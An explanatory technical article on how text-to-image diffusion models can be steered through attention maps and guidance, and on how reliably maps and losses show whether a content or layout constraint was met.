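# Steering what diffusion models depict through attention, and how reliable that control is

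## How a diffusion model makes a picture and where it can be steered

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Well-known model families include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image. A prompt gives only loose control. For example, "a dog on grass" doesn't specify where the dog stands or what else appears. Since 2022 researchers have developed methods that steer a trained model while it generates, without retraining it. Some edit the model's attention maps, some copy internal features from another image, and some push each step toward or away from a concept.

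An illustrator can discard the failures and keep the one good picture, but a service that promises "no nudity" or a layout tool that must place a dog inside a given box has a content constraint, meaning a stated requirement on the finished picture. To meet it, the service or tool supplies a steering signal, which may be a box, a mask, a reference image, the name of a concept, or a score computed inside the model. Even when the signal is exactly right, the picture can violate the constraint, because many computations lie between the signal and the picture.

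### From noise to picture

Most current models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained an encoder that compresses an image into this smaller array and a decoder that turns it back into an image. All the denoising happens on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. In FLUX.2, according to *ImageTTS* (2026), the latent is eight times smaller than the image in each direction and holds 32 numbers at each position, so a 1024 by 1024 pixel image becomes a 128 by 128 grid. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a larger, sixteenfold reduction.

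Training starts from the latent $x$ of a real image and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The noise schedule is the list of values $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. At the clean end, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and $\sigma_t$ is close to 0, and at the noisy end the reverse holds. The denoiser is a large network that takes $z_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Training lowers the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added.

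At generation time there is no $x$. The sampler (the procedure that runs the steps) draws pure noise and lets the denoiser predict the noise in it, $\hat\epsilon$. Solving the mixing equation for $x$, with the prediction in place of the true noise, gives the clean estimate, the model's one-step guess at the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

The sampler then mixes the clean estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several samplers, including the deterministic DDIM, in which the next latent is $z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\hat\epsilon$. DiffSynth-Studio's software guide *Qwen Image* gives a default of 30 steps for that model. Qwen-Image-2.0 has since cut its count from 40 to 4, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles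 compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4*. This leaves far fewer points at which anyone could intervene.

The clean estimate is useful for steering because the decoder can turn it into a viewable picture in the middle of a run. It is unreliable early on because the formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$. If $\sigma_t^2 = 1-\alpha_t^2$, a common choice, that factor is about 10 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 and about 0.5 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.9. Even a perfect denoiser would not help much at the very start, because its best guess is an average over all the pictures that might follow. If those pictures show a dog in many different positions, the average shows no recognizable dog.

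Newer models use a variant, rectified flow. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), connects the image $x$ and noise $\epsilon$ by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$. The network learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x$, and the estimate of the clean image is then $\hat{x}_0 = z_t - t\hat{v}$. Black Forest Labs (2025) describes its FLUX.2 model as a flow model too. Strictly, these are not diffusion models, but *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls both kinds diffusion models for convenience, and this looser usage is harmless when discussing how to steer them.

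### Amplifying the prompt

Simply feeding the prompt to the denoiser gives no way to adjust how closely the picture follows it. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. During sampling they run both predictions at every step and exaggerate the difference:

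$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

Suppose that for one number in the latent the prompted prediction is 0.5 and the unprompted one is 0.3. With $w = 3$ the sampler uses 1.1, well above both. Software often states the strength as $1+w$ instead. DiffSynth-Studio apparently does this, since its default for Qwen-Image is 4 and a setting of 1 switches guidance off. Stronger guidance makes the pictures less varied. The same subtraction with an unwanted concept in the formula is called negative guidance.

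Ho and Salimans warn that the bracket, a difference of two network outputs, is not in general the gradient of any classifier. The sampler is therefore not necessarily raising a score for how much the image looks like the prompt. Classifier-free guidance pushes hard in a direction that usually suits the prompt, but it doesn't check what the image contains, so a high $w$ is no evidence that the dog is there.

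### Attention

Inside the denoiser each image location has a vector of numbers, and so does each token of the prompt, a token being a word or part of one. Attention is the operation by which one vector takes in information from others. Learned matrices turn the vectors into queries, keys and values. The query of the receiving vector, compared with the key of each possible source, determines how much weight that source gets. The value is what the source then contributes. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a query:

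$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total, so that every row of $A$ sums to one. The three kinds of attention that matter for steering differ only in where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ come from:

- Cross-attention: $Q = Q_{img}$, $K = K_{txt}$, $V = V_{txt}$. Image locations read from the prompt.
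- Self-attention: $Q = Q_{img}$, $K = K_{img}$, $V = V_{img}$. Image locations read from one another.
- Joint attention: $Q = [Q_{txt}; Q_{img}]$, $K = [K_{txt}; K_{img}]$, $V = [V_{txt}; V_{img}]$, where the semicolon means stacking. Everything reads from everything.

Suppose one image location has the query (2, 0, 1, 0), and the prompt tokens "dog", "on" and "grass" have the keys (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2. Here $d$ is 4, so dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which total 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.665 for "dog", 0.090 for "on" and 0.245 for "grass", and the location receives the three value vectors mixed in those proportions. Because the weights always sum to 1, raising the score of "grass" from 1 to 3 lowers the weight of "dog" to 0.259, even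 though the score of "dog" has not changed.

Repeating this for every location and keeping only the weights for "dog" gives a small greyscale image, the cross-attention map of that token. The weights that image locations place on one another form a self-attention map. A real model computes a separate map for "dog" at each step, in each layer and for each attention head (several heads run in parallel within a layer), so anyone who refers to "the" map has chosen which of these to average.

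*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) divides the joint attention matrix into four blocks: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. The image-to-text block does the work of cross-attention, but the weights in each row of the joint matrix now sum to one across text and image tokens together. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) counts 4,096 image tokens for a 1024 by 1024 picture. If each of them scored 0 in the toy example, the weight of "dog" would fall from 0.665 to about 0.002, though its ratio to the weight of "grass" would stay the same. A threshold tuned on cross-attention maps therefore cannot be reused unchanged for joint attention.

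### U-Nets and transformers

The denoiser in the earlier Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) explains that convolutions (small local filters) extract nearby detail, cross-attention brings in the text, and self-attention supplies the context of the whole image. Cross-attention uses the prompt's vectors to update the image features but leaves those vectors unchanged.

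In a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), the prompt's vectors change as well. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that after a layer of joint attention, the text vectors carry information about the current state of the picture, which later layers then use. The effect of an edit to one block of the attention matrix can therefore also travel through another block.

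By late 2026, transformers have largely replaced U-Nets in new open models. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (November 2026) treats MM-DiT as the modern standard and U-Nets as its predecessors. Esser and colleagues introduced MM-DiT, which uses separate weights for text and image and joins the two only in attention. Later models differ in how many blocks keep text and image separate. According to *RT-Lynx* (2026), Qwen-Image keeps two streams, FLUX.1 has 19 two-stream blocks and 38 single-stream ones, and Z-Image runs everything in one stream. *ImageTTS* counts five two-stream blocks followed by 20 single-stream ones in the small FLUX.2-klein-4B. MOSS-Image (October 2026) is single-stream.

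So is Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September 2026 with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. However, the French-language news report *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* describes masks that limit which tokens can attend to which, and a cache that holds the instructions and any input images as fixed context. If the context is fixed, information presumably flows only from it to the emerging picture, much as in a U-Net.

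Much of the research on attention control predates this shift. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both U-Nets, are frequent test models in the catalogue of methods that Hua and colleagues compiled in 2025. The strongest image models are also closed. On Alibaba's own benchmark, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 67 against 60.2 for Qwen-Image-2.1. Outsiders cannot see the attention maps of such models, or even their parameter counts, so only the developers could apply methods that need access to a model's internals.

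### Points of intervention

The starting noise is the first thing a user can change when generating an image. Fixing the random seed makes the noise repeatable, though according to DiffSynth-Studio, different graphics cards produce different results when the card generates the noise. Inversion looks for a starting noise from which the model approximately reproduces a given image. SDEdit, a simpler method, adds noise to an existing image only part of the way through the schedule and denoises from there. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Image Editing with Diffusion Models*, put the usual range for this added noise at 0.3 to 0.6 of the full schedule.

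The next place to steer is the text embedding, the set of vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt. A method can change the embedding without changing the words. For example, null-text inversion, which Wang and colleagues also describe, adjusts the embedding of the *empty* prompt at each step until the model restores the original image accurately. Within the denoiser, a method can overwrite or bias the attention maps, or change the latent until the maps look right. It can also replace internal features with ones recorded from another image. After the denoiser finishes a step, a method can change the noise prediction, as classifier-free guidance does. Finally, a filter can block the finished image, or an editor can repair it.

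The timing of a change to attention matters as much as its location. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in FLUX.1 over ten prompts. The prompt's influence on the image was concentrated in the first three sampling steps, after which image locations attended mostly to one another. When the same architecture edited a reference image, attention to that image stayed dominant for most of the run. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that changing attention to the prompt late in sampling has little effect, while attention to a reference image needs monitoring almost to the end.

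### What there is to check

Suppose a user requires a dog in the left half of the picture. One can check the signal supplied, by confirming that the sampler received the box the user drew and that the box is attached to the token "dog". One can also check the model's internal state, for instance whether the cross-attention map for "dog" is concentrated in the box, or whether the guidance loss, the number that a steering method tries to lower, is low. Finally, one can check the picture itself with an object detector, a classifier, a vision-language model or a person. The constraint concerns the picture, so a pass on the signal or the internal state is at best indirect evidence that it was met. The clean estimate gives more direct evidence, since a detector can examine it once decoded, but the sampler may still alter what it shows.

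A check on the picture is better evidence when it uses a tool that was not used to generate it. Ho and Salimans raised this concern about classifier guidance, an older method that moves each step along a classifier's gradient. Doing so resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, and might improve classifier-based scores for that reason alone.

For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the requested box and $B$ the box that a detector draws around the object it finds,

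$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels out of a combined 15,000, an IoU of 0.33. IoU measures how closely the boxes match, which is not quite the same as whether an object is inside the requested box. A dog that fills a 50 by 50 square entirely inside a requested 100 by 100 box scores 0.25, lower than a dog that fills the shifted box and is half outside the requested one.

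## What attention maps reveal about the picture

Suppose Stable Diffusion draws a dog on grass from a prompt alone, with no box or attention editing. If the cross-attention map for "dog" is brightest in the left half of the image, the dog is probably there. Researchers have measured how reliably such inferences hold. They have also found that the maps contain information besides position, and that the map for one object can highlight a different object.

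### One heat map per word

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined a word's cross-attention maps from all steps, layers and heads into a single heat map, by a method they call DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps). The layers of a U-Net work at different resolutions, so DAAM first enlarges every map to the size of the picture and then adds them all up. For word $k$ and pixel $(x,y)$,

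$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,\,l,\,h}\tilde{A}_{t,l,h,k}[x,y]$$

where $\tilde{A}_{t,l,h,k}$ is the enlarged map from step $t$, layer $l$ and head $h$. Dividing the sum by the number of maps gives an average, which has the same shape. To get a mask with a sharp edge, DAAM keeps every pixel whose value is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the map's own maximum. If the hottest pixel has the value 50 and $\tau$ is 0.4, the mask consists of all pixels at 20 or above.

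To test the masks, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and outlined by hand each countable noun that appeared in a picture. With $\tau = 0.4$, the mean IoU between the masks and the outlines was 0.65 for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels and 0.61 for all nouns. Two equal boxes have an IoU of 0.65 when one is shifted sideways by about a fifth of its width, so the masks are only roughly right. Marking the entire picture as the object scores about 0.2, while Mask2Former, a segmentation model trained on COCO's outlines, reached 0.84 on the 80 kinds. DAAM's scores fell slightly, to 0.61 and 0.58, when the researchers swapped nouns between captions to produce odd scenes.

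Human raters judged the heat maps for verbs and adjectives about as good as those for nouns, but those for numerals and adverbs only fair. A map for "four" is therefore weak evidence of how many giraffes the picture contains.

The outlines covered only objects that appeared in the picture, so the scores measure how well DAAM locates an object that is present. They don't show what the map looks like when the object is missing. Because the threshold is a fraction of the map's own maximum, the mask is never empty. If a prompt for a dog produces only grass, the mask still marks some region as "dog".

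### Choosing heads, and maps for transformers

DAAM treats all attention heads alike. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) average only the maps from the heads most relevant to a concept. To find these heads, they use 34 concepts, such as animals or electronics, each with ten example words. While the model generates random pictures, they compare the image queries in each head with the keys of one word per concept, and give the head a point for the concept whose word receives the most attention. The heads with the most points for "animals" then supply the map for "monkey".

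On 100 animal pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, the 30 most relevant heads gave a mean IoU of 0.777, compared with 0.754 for DAAM and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads. The improvement over DAAM depends on how many heads are used. At the same threshold, 20 heads scored 0.700 and 40 heads 0.741, both below DAAM, and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same benchmark. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, which suggests that heads differ in what they track.

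In one example, the model was given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" and drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The attention heads associated with animals highlighted only the rodent, and those associated with electronics highlighted only the computer mouse, which separated the two meanings that DAAM had merged.

In transformers with joint attention, the raw weights between image and text give maps only for words in the prompt, and adding a word to the prompt changes the picture. *ConceptAttention* avoids this by running extra concept words, such as "cat" and "sky", alongside the prompt. The concept words attend to the image and to one another, while the image and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same. The method then compares the *outputs* of the attention layer, where $o_x$ holds the output vectors of the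 image locations and $o_c$ those of the concepts:

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^\top)$$

Each location thus divides a total weight of 1 among the listed concepts. The authors tested the method on real photographs, which they encoded, mixed with noise to the middle of the schedule and passed through a fast version of FLUX. The mean IoU scores were:

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation (one main object) | PascalVOC (one class) | PascalVOC (several classes) |
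|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion U-Net | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Raw FLUX cross-attention | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| DINO, a vision model used without any text | 0.69 | 0.64 | not tested |
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

DINO receives no class name, yet it scores within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation, so a method can score high there just by finding the most prominent thing in a photograph. In both single-object tests, the evaluators also told the text-based methods which class was present. The test with several classes is closer to what a layout tool needs, since the method must tell the dog from the cat next to it. ConceptAttention is far ahead on that test, but its regions still get only about half the score of a perfect match.

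### Identity and colour inside the map

An influential study from the U-Net period, *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that a cross-attention map holds more than the position of the thing a word names. Liu, Wang and colleagues generated pictures from prompts of the form "a red car", with ten colours, and "a sheep standing in the park", with ten animals. They then trained small two-layer neural networks to guess the colour or animal from an attention map alone.

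The classifiers recognised "sheep" from the cross-attention map of the animal word with 98% accuracy, averaged over the layers listed, and "dog" with 95%. They recognised orange from the map of the colour word with 93% accuracy and red with 76%. Accuracy was much lower with self-attention maps, between 36% and 59% for the five animals reported and between 0% and 19% for the five colours, where guessing among ten equally frequent colours would give 10%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the outlines in self-attention maps, which help to tell a horse from a tiger but not a red car from a green one.

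Outlines could also explain some of the success with cross-attention, because the map for "sheep" is roughly sheep-shaped, but they can't easily explain the colours. Those may come from the way attention is calculated. Each map depends on a query from the image and a key from the word, so it can retain traces of both. Even the map for "car" revealed the colour 80% of the time for an orange car, 54% for a white one and 26% for a green one, because the text encoder had already mixed the colour into the vector for "car". The map for "a" revealed almost nothing apart from traces of white and red.

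A classifier's success shows that the maps contain the information, but the model may not use it. Liu and colleagues therefore also copied maps from one generation into another. When they put the map for "dog" into every layer of a run that should have produced a rabbit, the dog did not turn fully into a rabbit. This shows that a cross-attention map carries an object's identity as well as its position, so reusing one to preserve a layout risks preserving the old object too.

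Conversely, an attribute can spread without any change in the maps. Tang and colleagues generated a "rusty" shovel in a clean shed, then held all cross-attention maps fixed while changing the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". In Stable Diffusion 2.0 the prompt affects the image only through cross-attention, so with the weights fixed, the change must have come through the value vectors, which attention maps do not show. The map for "rusty" did extend well beyond the shovel, which was some indication that the adjective could affect the shed. Over a larger sample of captions, an adjective's map covered 78% of its noun's map on average, while the noun's map covered only 62% of the adjective's.

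### The purple carrot

A colour word in the prompt can also move an object's attention map onto the wrong object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier. The classifier adds noise to an existing picture, has the model predict that noise under several candidate prompts, and picks the prompt with the smallest error. In a picture of a carrot beside an eggplant, the DAAM map for "carrot" fell on the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and another object".

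The misrouted attention seems to be a feature of cross-attention itself, not a result of the model having learned that carrots are orange. Fathi and colleagues found the same dependence of attention on the colour in the prompt when they used artificial pictures with unusual colours. Learned associations between objects and colours do seem to explain the prediction errors, which were concentrated on the eggplant with ordinary colours and on the carrot with swapped colours. The result of Liu and colleagues for "car" suggests a mechanism for the misrouted attention, since a vector for "carrot" that has absorbed "purple" will match purple regions.

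In this setting, unlike in ordinary generation, the picture existed before the prompt and contradicted it. A model generating freely can paint the carrot purple. Fathi and colleagues ran one full reconstruction, of a table and a round clock, with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square forms appeared on the clock while the table hardly changed, and the distortion disappeared when they left out "square". This one scene shows that misbinding can reach the finished picture, but not how often it does. The carrot example shows that a compact, clear map for an object's name may lie on something else.

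### Forecasting from early maps

A heat map summed over the whole run is available too late to prevent a failure, and it doesn't show how attention changed between steps. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the DAAM maps of each step separate, for 60 prompts with 16 seeds each on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured how widely a map spreads by its entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the word's attention at position $i$. Attention spread evenly over 4,096 positions has an entropy of 8.3, and over 41 positions, 3.7. In their case studies, the maps were broad and shifted considerably in the first steps, then settled and changed little towards the end. Xiao and Legrady warn that viewers may take such maps as proof that a word caused a region, although attention neither outlines the object accurately nor fully explains the mechanism.

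Still, an early map can be a useful predictor of the finished picture's quality. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to predict a finished picture's score from the cross-attention maps of the unfinished one. The score comes from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They used 15,000 prompts for training and 5,000 others for testing, with 25 sampling steps per picture. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

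| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FLUX | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The AUC exceeds 0.9 only for FLUX, and only well into the run. At step 5, the default, about one pair in eight is ranked in the wrong order on FLUX. The test was also somewhat easier than ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues chose pictures whose scores covered a wide range.

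The probe is good enough for saving computation. Screening ten seeds with it and finishing only the best took 43 seconds, against 147 seconds for finishing all ten. However, it doesn't test whether an image meets a content constraint. "Good" here means a preference score above the median, and an attractive picture can score above the median even if it lacks the dog it was supposed to show. The probe agreed with human preferences 74% of the time, but that figure also measures overall quality.

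Cui and colleagues show some examples involving objects. In one, a picture of a child in a playroom lacked the building blocks it should have contained, and at step 5 the attention map for the blocks was scattered over the frame. When a picture had too few objects, the attention tended to collapse onto one region, and when it had too many, the attention tended to break up into several weak spots. These are selected cases, and they don't report how often a scattered map precedes a missing object or how often the object appears anyway. A service would need both rates before it could reject pictures on this basis.

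### When a concept becomes fixed

The forecasts rest on correlation. A favourable starting noise might produce both a compact early map and a good final picture, in which case making the map more compact would not improve the picture. Testing this requires changing the map during the run and checking the result.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) change the prompt while the picture is being generated. They begin with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switch at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judges whether the person in the finished picture is old. Until the switch, the run is identical to one that keeps the neutral prompt, so any difference in the outcome must come from the new wording. They also discard starting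 noises that already produce the concept under the neutral prompt. Repeating the experiment at every step, with 100 seeds, gives the probability that a concept still appears in the picture when the prompt first mentions it at that step.

They applied this to about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models. Style, weather, season and time of day became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later still. On a scale from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished), SDXL could still add an accessory half the time at 0.41, Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 0.46 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 0.53. The rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, generally fixed these features earlier than the others. The timing also depends on context. In a living room scene, a horse has to be added to the prompt earlier than a cat, presumably because the half-formed room leaves little space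 for an unlikely animal.

These results refine Yang and colleagues' finding that attention to the prompt in FLUX.1 is concentrated in the first three steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, also a rectified-flow transformer, a new word could still add an accessory nearly halfway through the 50 steps. So weak attention late in a run is a poor guide to whether the prompt still influences the picture.

Removing a concept proved harder than adding one. When a run began with the concept in the prompt and then switched to the neutral wording, the switch usually had to come earlier than it did for adding a concept. Sammani and colleagues treat this as a secondary result because the timing varied a lot between concepts and the deletion measure was less stable. Still, it suggests that a filter that changes the prompt only after a forbidden object becomes visible may well act too late.

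The same study compares the timing of the prompt switch with attention maps, though only by eye. For several concepts in SDXL, the DAAM map of the inserted word was usually compact when the switch came early enough for the concept to appear, and weak or scattered when it came too late. The experiment shows that the words caused the concept to appear. But switching the prompt changes keys and values together, so the experiment does not show whether a compact map helps produce the object or only accompanies it.

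### What a map can certify

The best direct evidence on whether maps reveal missing objects comes from another experiment by Tang and colleagues. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts naming two objects, either of the same kind ("a giraffe and a zebra") or of different kinds ("a cake and a bus"), and asked people which objects they saw. Both objects appeared in 52% of the same-kind pictures and 61% of the different-kind pictures. The researchers then measured the overlap (IoU) between the two words' DAAM masks. When the IoU was 0.4 or less, 72% to 78% of the pictures contained both objects, depending on whether the objects were of the same kind. When it was 0.6 or more, only 10% to 36% did.

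Heavy overlap is therefore a good reason to discard a picture and try another seed. Slight overlap is only weak evidence that all the objects are present, because more than a fifth of those pictures still lacked one. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an old model, and newer ones presumably omit objects less often, which would change these percentages. Setting a threshold for a current model would require a similar experiment on that model, with people or a detector checking the pictures.

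Attention maps show where an object is more reliably than whether it is there at all. Once a detector or a person has confirmed that an image contains a dog, for example, the dog's heat map will usually show whether it is in the left or right half of the frame. With a typical IoU around 0.65, the map is not precise enough to show whether the dog's tail crosses the edge of a tight box. Maps are this reliable only in unguided generation, because a map that a steering method has optimised may look right only because it was optimised.

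Attention maps are least useful for a constraint such as "no nudity". DAAM only produces maps for words in the prompt, but a model can generate things the prompt doesn't mention. ConceptAttention can produce a map for a concept that isn't in the prompt, but its softmax ranks the listed concepts against one another at each location. Some concept always ranks first, even if none fits well, and a low weight for "nudity" may only mean that "person" or "skin" fit the same region better.

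## Steering layout through cross-attention

If the cross-attention map for "dog" usually marks where the dog appears, changing the map during generation might move the dog. Some layout methods change the map directly, while others change the noisy latent until the model computes a better map. Changing the latent has mostly given better placement, but neither approach ensures that the dog appears at all.

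### Reusing the maps of an existing picture

Changing one word of a prompt often changes the whole composition, even with the same random seed. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, introduced a method that avoids this. It generates two pictures in parallel from the same starting noise, one with the original prompt and one with the edited prompt. At each step, the method records the cross-attention maps $M_t$ from denoising the original picture, then uses them to denoise the edited picture in place of its own maps, $M_t^*$. The value vectors still come from the edited prompt, so each image location keeps the attention weights it had in the original picture but receives the content of the new words.

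When the user swaps one word for another, such as "car" for "bicycle", the new word takes over the old word's map. The copying stops at a chosen step $\tau$. Since $t$ counts down from pure noise to the finished picture, the rule is:

$$\hat M_t = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } t \ge \tau \\ M_t^* & \text{if } t < \tau \end{cases}$$

When the user adds a phrase, such as "children drawing of" before "a castle next to a river", the method copies maps only for the words that both prompts share. It can also multiply one word's map by a factor between −2 and 2, for example to make a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy.

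The early steps determine the composition, so copying maps only in those steps keeps the layout while letting the shapes adapt later. When Hertz and colleagues copied the maps at every step, a requested car came out as a bicycle. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues later found that the map for an animal word also carries the animal's identity. The same property can be useful, as when copying just the map for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly's shape and appearance while the prompt changed what it was sitting on.

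A user who draws a box has no earlier picture with the right attention maps to copy, so a layout tool must use the box itself as the target for attention.

### Forward guidance

Chen, Laina and Vedaldi (2023), in *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance*, compared two ways of doing this, which they named forward and backward guidance. Forward guidance blends a box-shaped window into the map. Let $A_{ui}$ be the attention that image location $u$ gives to token $i$, here "dog". The window $g_u$ has a constant value inside the box, falls quickly to zero outside it, and sums to 1 over all locations. In each chosen layer the method replaces the map with

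$$A_{ui} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{ui} + \lambda\, g_u \sum_v A_{vi}$$

The strength $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum at the end is the total attention that "dog" receives across the picture, so the update moves this attention around without adding to it.

Suppose the picture has four locations, which give "dog" the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the box covers the first two. The box then holds 0.30 of the total weight. The window is 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the first location gets 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, and the others get 0.44, 0.06 and 0.08. The box's share rises from 0.30 to 0.86.

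These values still need adjusting, because the weights at each location must sum to 1 over all the tokens. At the first location, the weight for "dog" has risen to 0.42, while the other tokens' weights still total 0.9. Chen and colleagues restore the sum with a softmax over the tokens. If they instead divided each weight by the total at its location, the four "dog" weights would become 0.32, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.12, and the box's share would fall to 0.77.

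Their experiments used $\lambda = 0.8$ in every cross-attention layer for the first 40 of 51 steps. The extra arithmetic takes almost no time.

### Backward guidance

Backward guidance never writes to the map. It measures how far the map is from the target and changes the latent to reduce that distance. The guidance loss, which Chen and colleagues call an energy, is the share of attention *outside* the box $B$, squared:

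$$E = \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{u \in B} A_{ui}}{\sum_u A_{ui}}\right)^2$$

For the same four locations, the share inside the box is 0.30, so the energy is (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. If the updates raise the share to 0.8, the energy falls to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

To lower the energy, the method needs to know how each number in the latent affects it. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how to adjust a network's weights in training, supplies this gradient while the weights stay fixed. The latent then takes a small step downhill:

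$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta\, s_t^2\, \nabla_{z_t} \sum_{\gamma} E^{(\gamma)}$$

Here $\gamma$ runs over the chosen layers, $\eta$ sets the strength, and $s_t$ is the ratio of noise to signal at step $t$, which gives the early steps more weight. By default, the method makes five such updates before denoising at each of the first ten steps, then runs the remaining steps normally. Generating a picture takes about 8 seconds, compared with 4 without guidance.

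Because of the squaring, the push to move attention into the box weakens as the share inside it grows. The slope of the energy with respect to the share is −1.4 at a share of 0.30 and −0.4 at 0.8. The energy depends only on proportions, so it would still be 0.49 if all four weights were ten times smaller. A faint map in the right place therefore counts as a success, which is one of several ways that a low loss can accompany a wrong picture.

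### Why overwriting the map is not enough

Forward guidance changes what image locations receive from one word, but other parts of the computation also influence the layout. The text encoder mixes information between words, so neighbouring words also carry some of the content of "dog". In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, forward guidance moved the attention for "two climbers" into a box, but the maps for "climbing" and "a" stayed elsewhere, and the picture did not follow the box. Backward guidance shifted these other maps too, because the model computes all of them from the same latent.

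Stable Diffusion's text encoder also places a start token before the prompt and fills the unused positions after it with padding tokens. The padding tokens' maps tend to highlight the foreground objects, and the start token's map tends to cover the background. To test how much information the padding carries, Chen and colleagues replaced the vector of every word in a caption with vectors from that caption's padding tokens. In the examples they show, the pictures still closely resembled the originals in content and layout. A method that moves only the map for "dog" therefore leaves the layout information in the padding tokens in place.

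Forward guidance can deal with this by steering the padding tokens towards the union of all the boxes and the start token towards the area outside them. This improved the results, but the stronger intervention sometimes damaged the picture. When Chen and colleagues applied backward guidance to the padding tokens alone, the foreground objects moved as a group.

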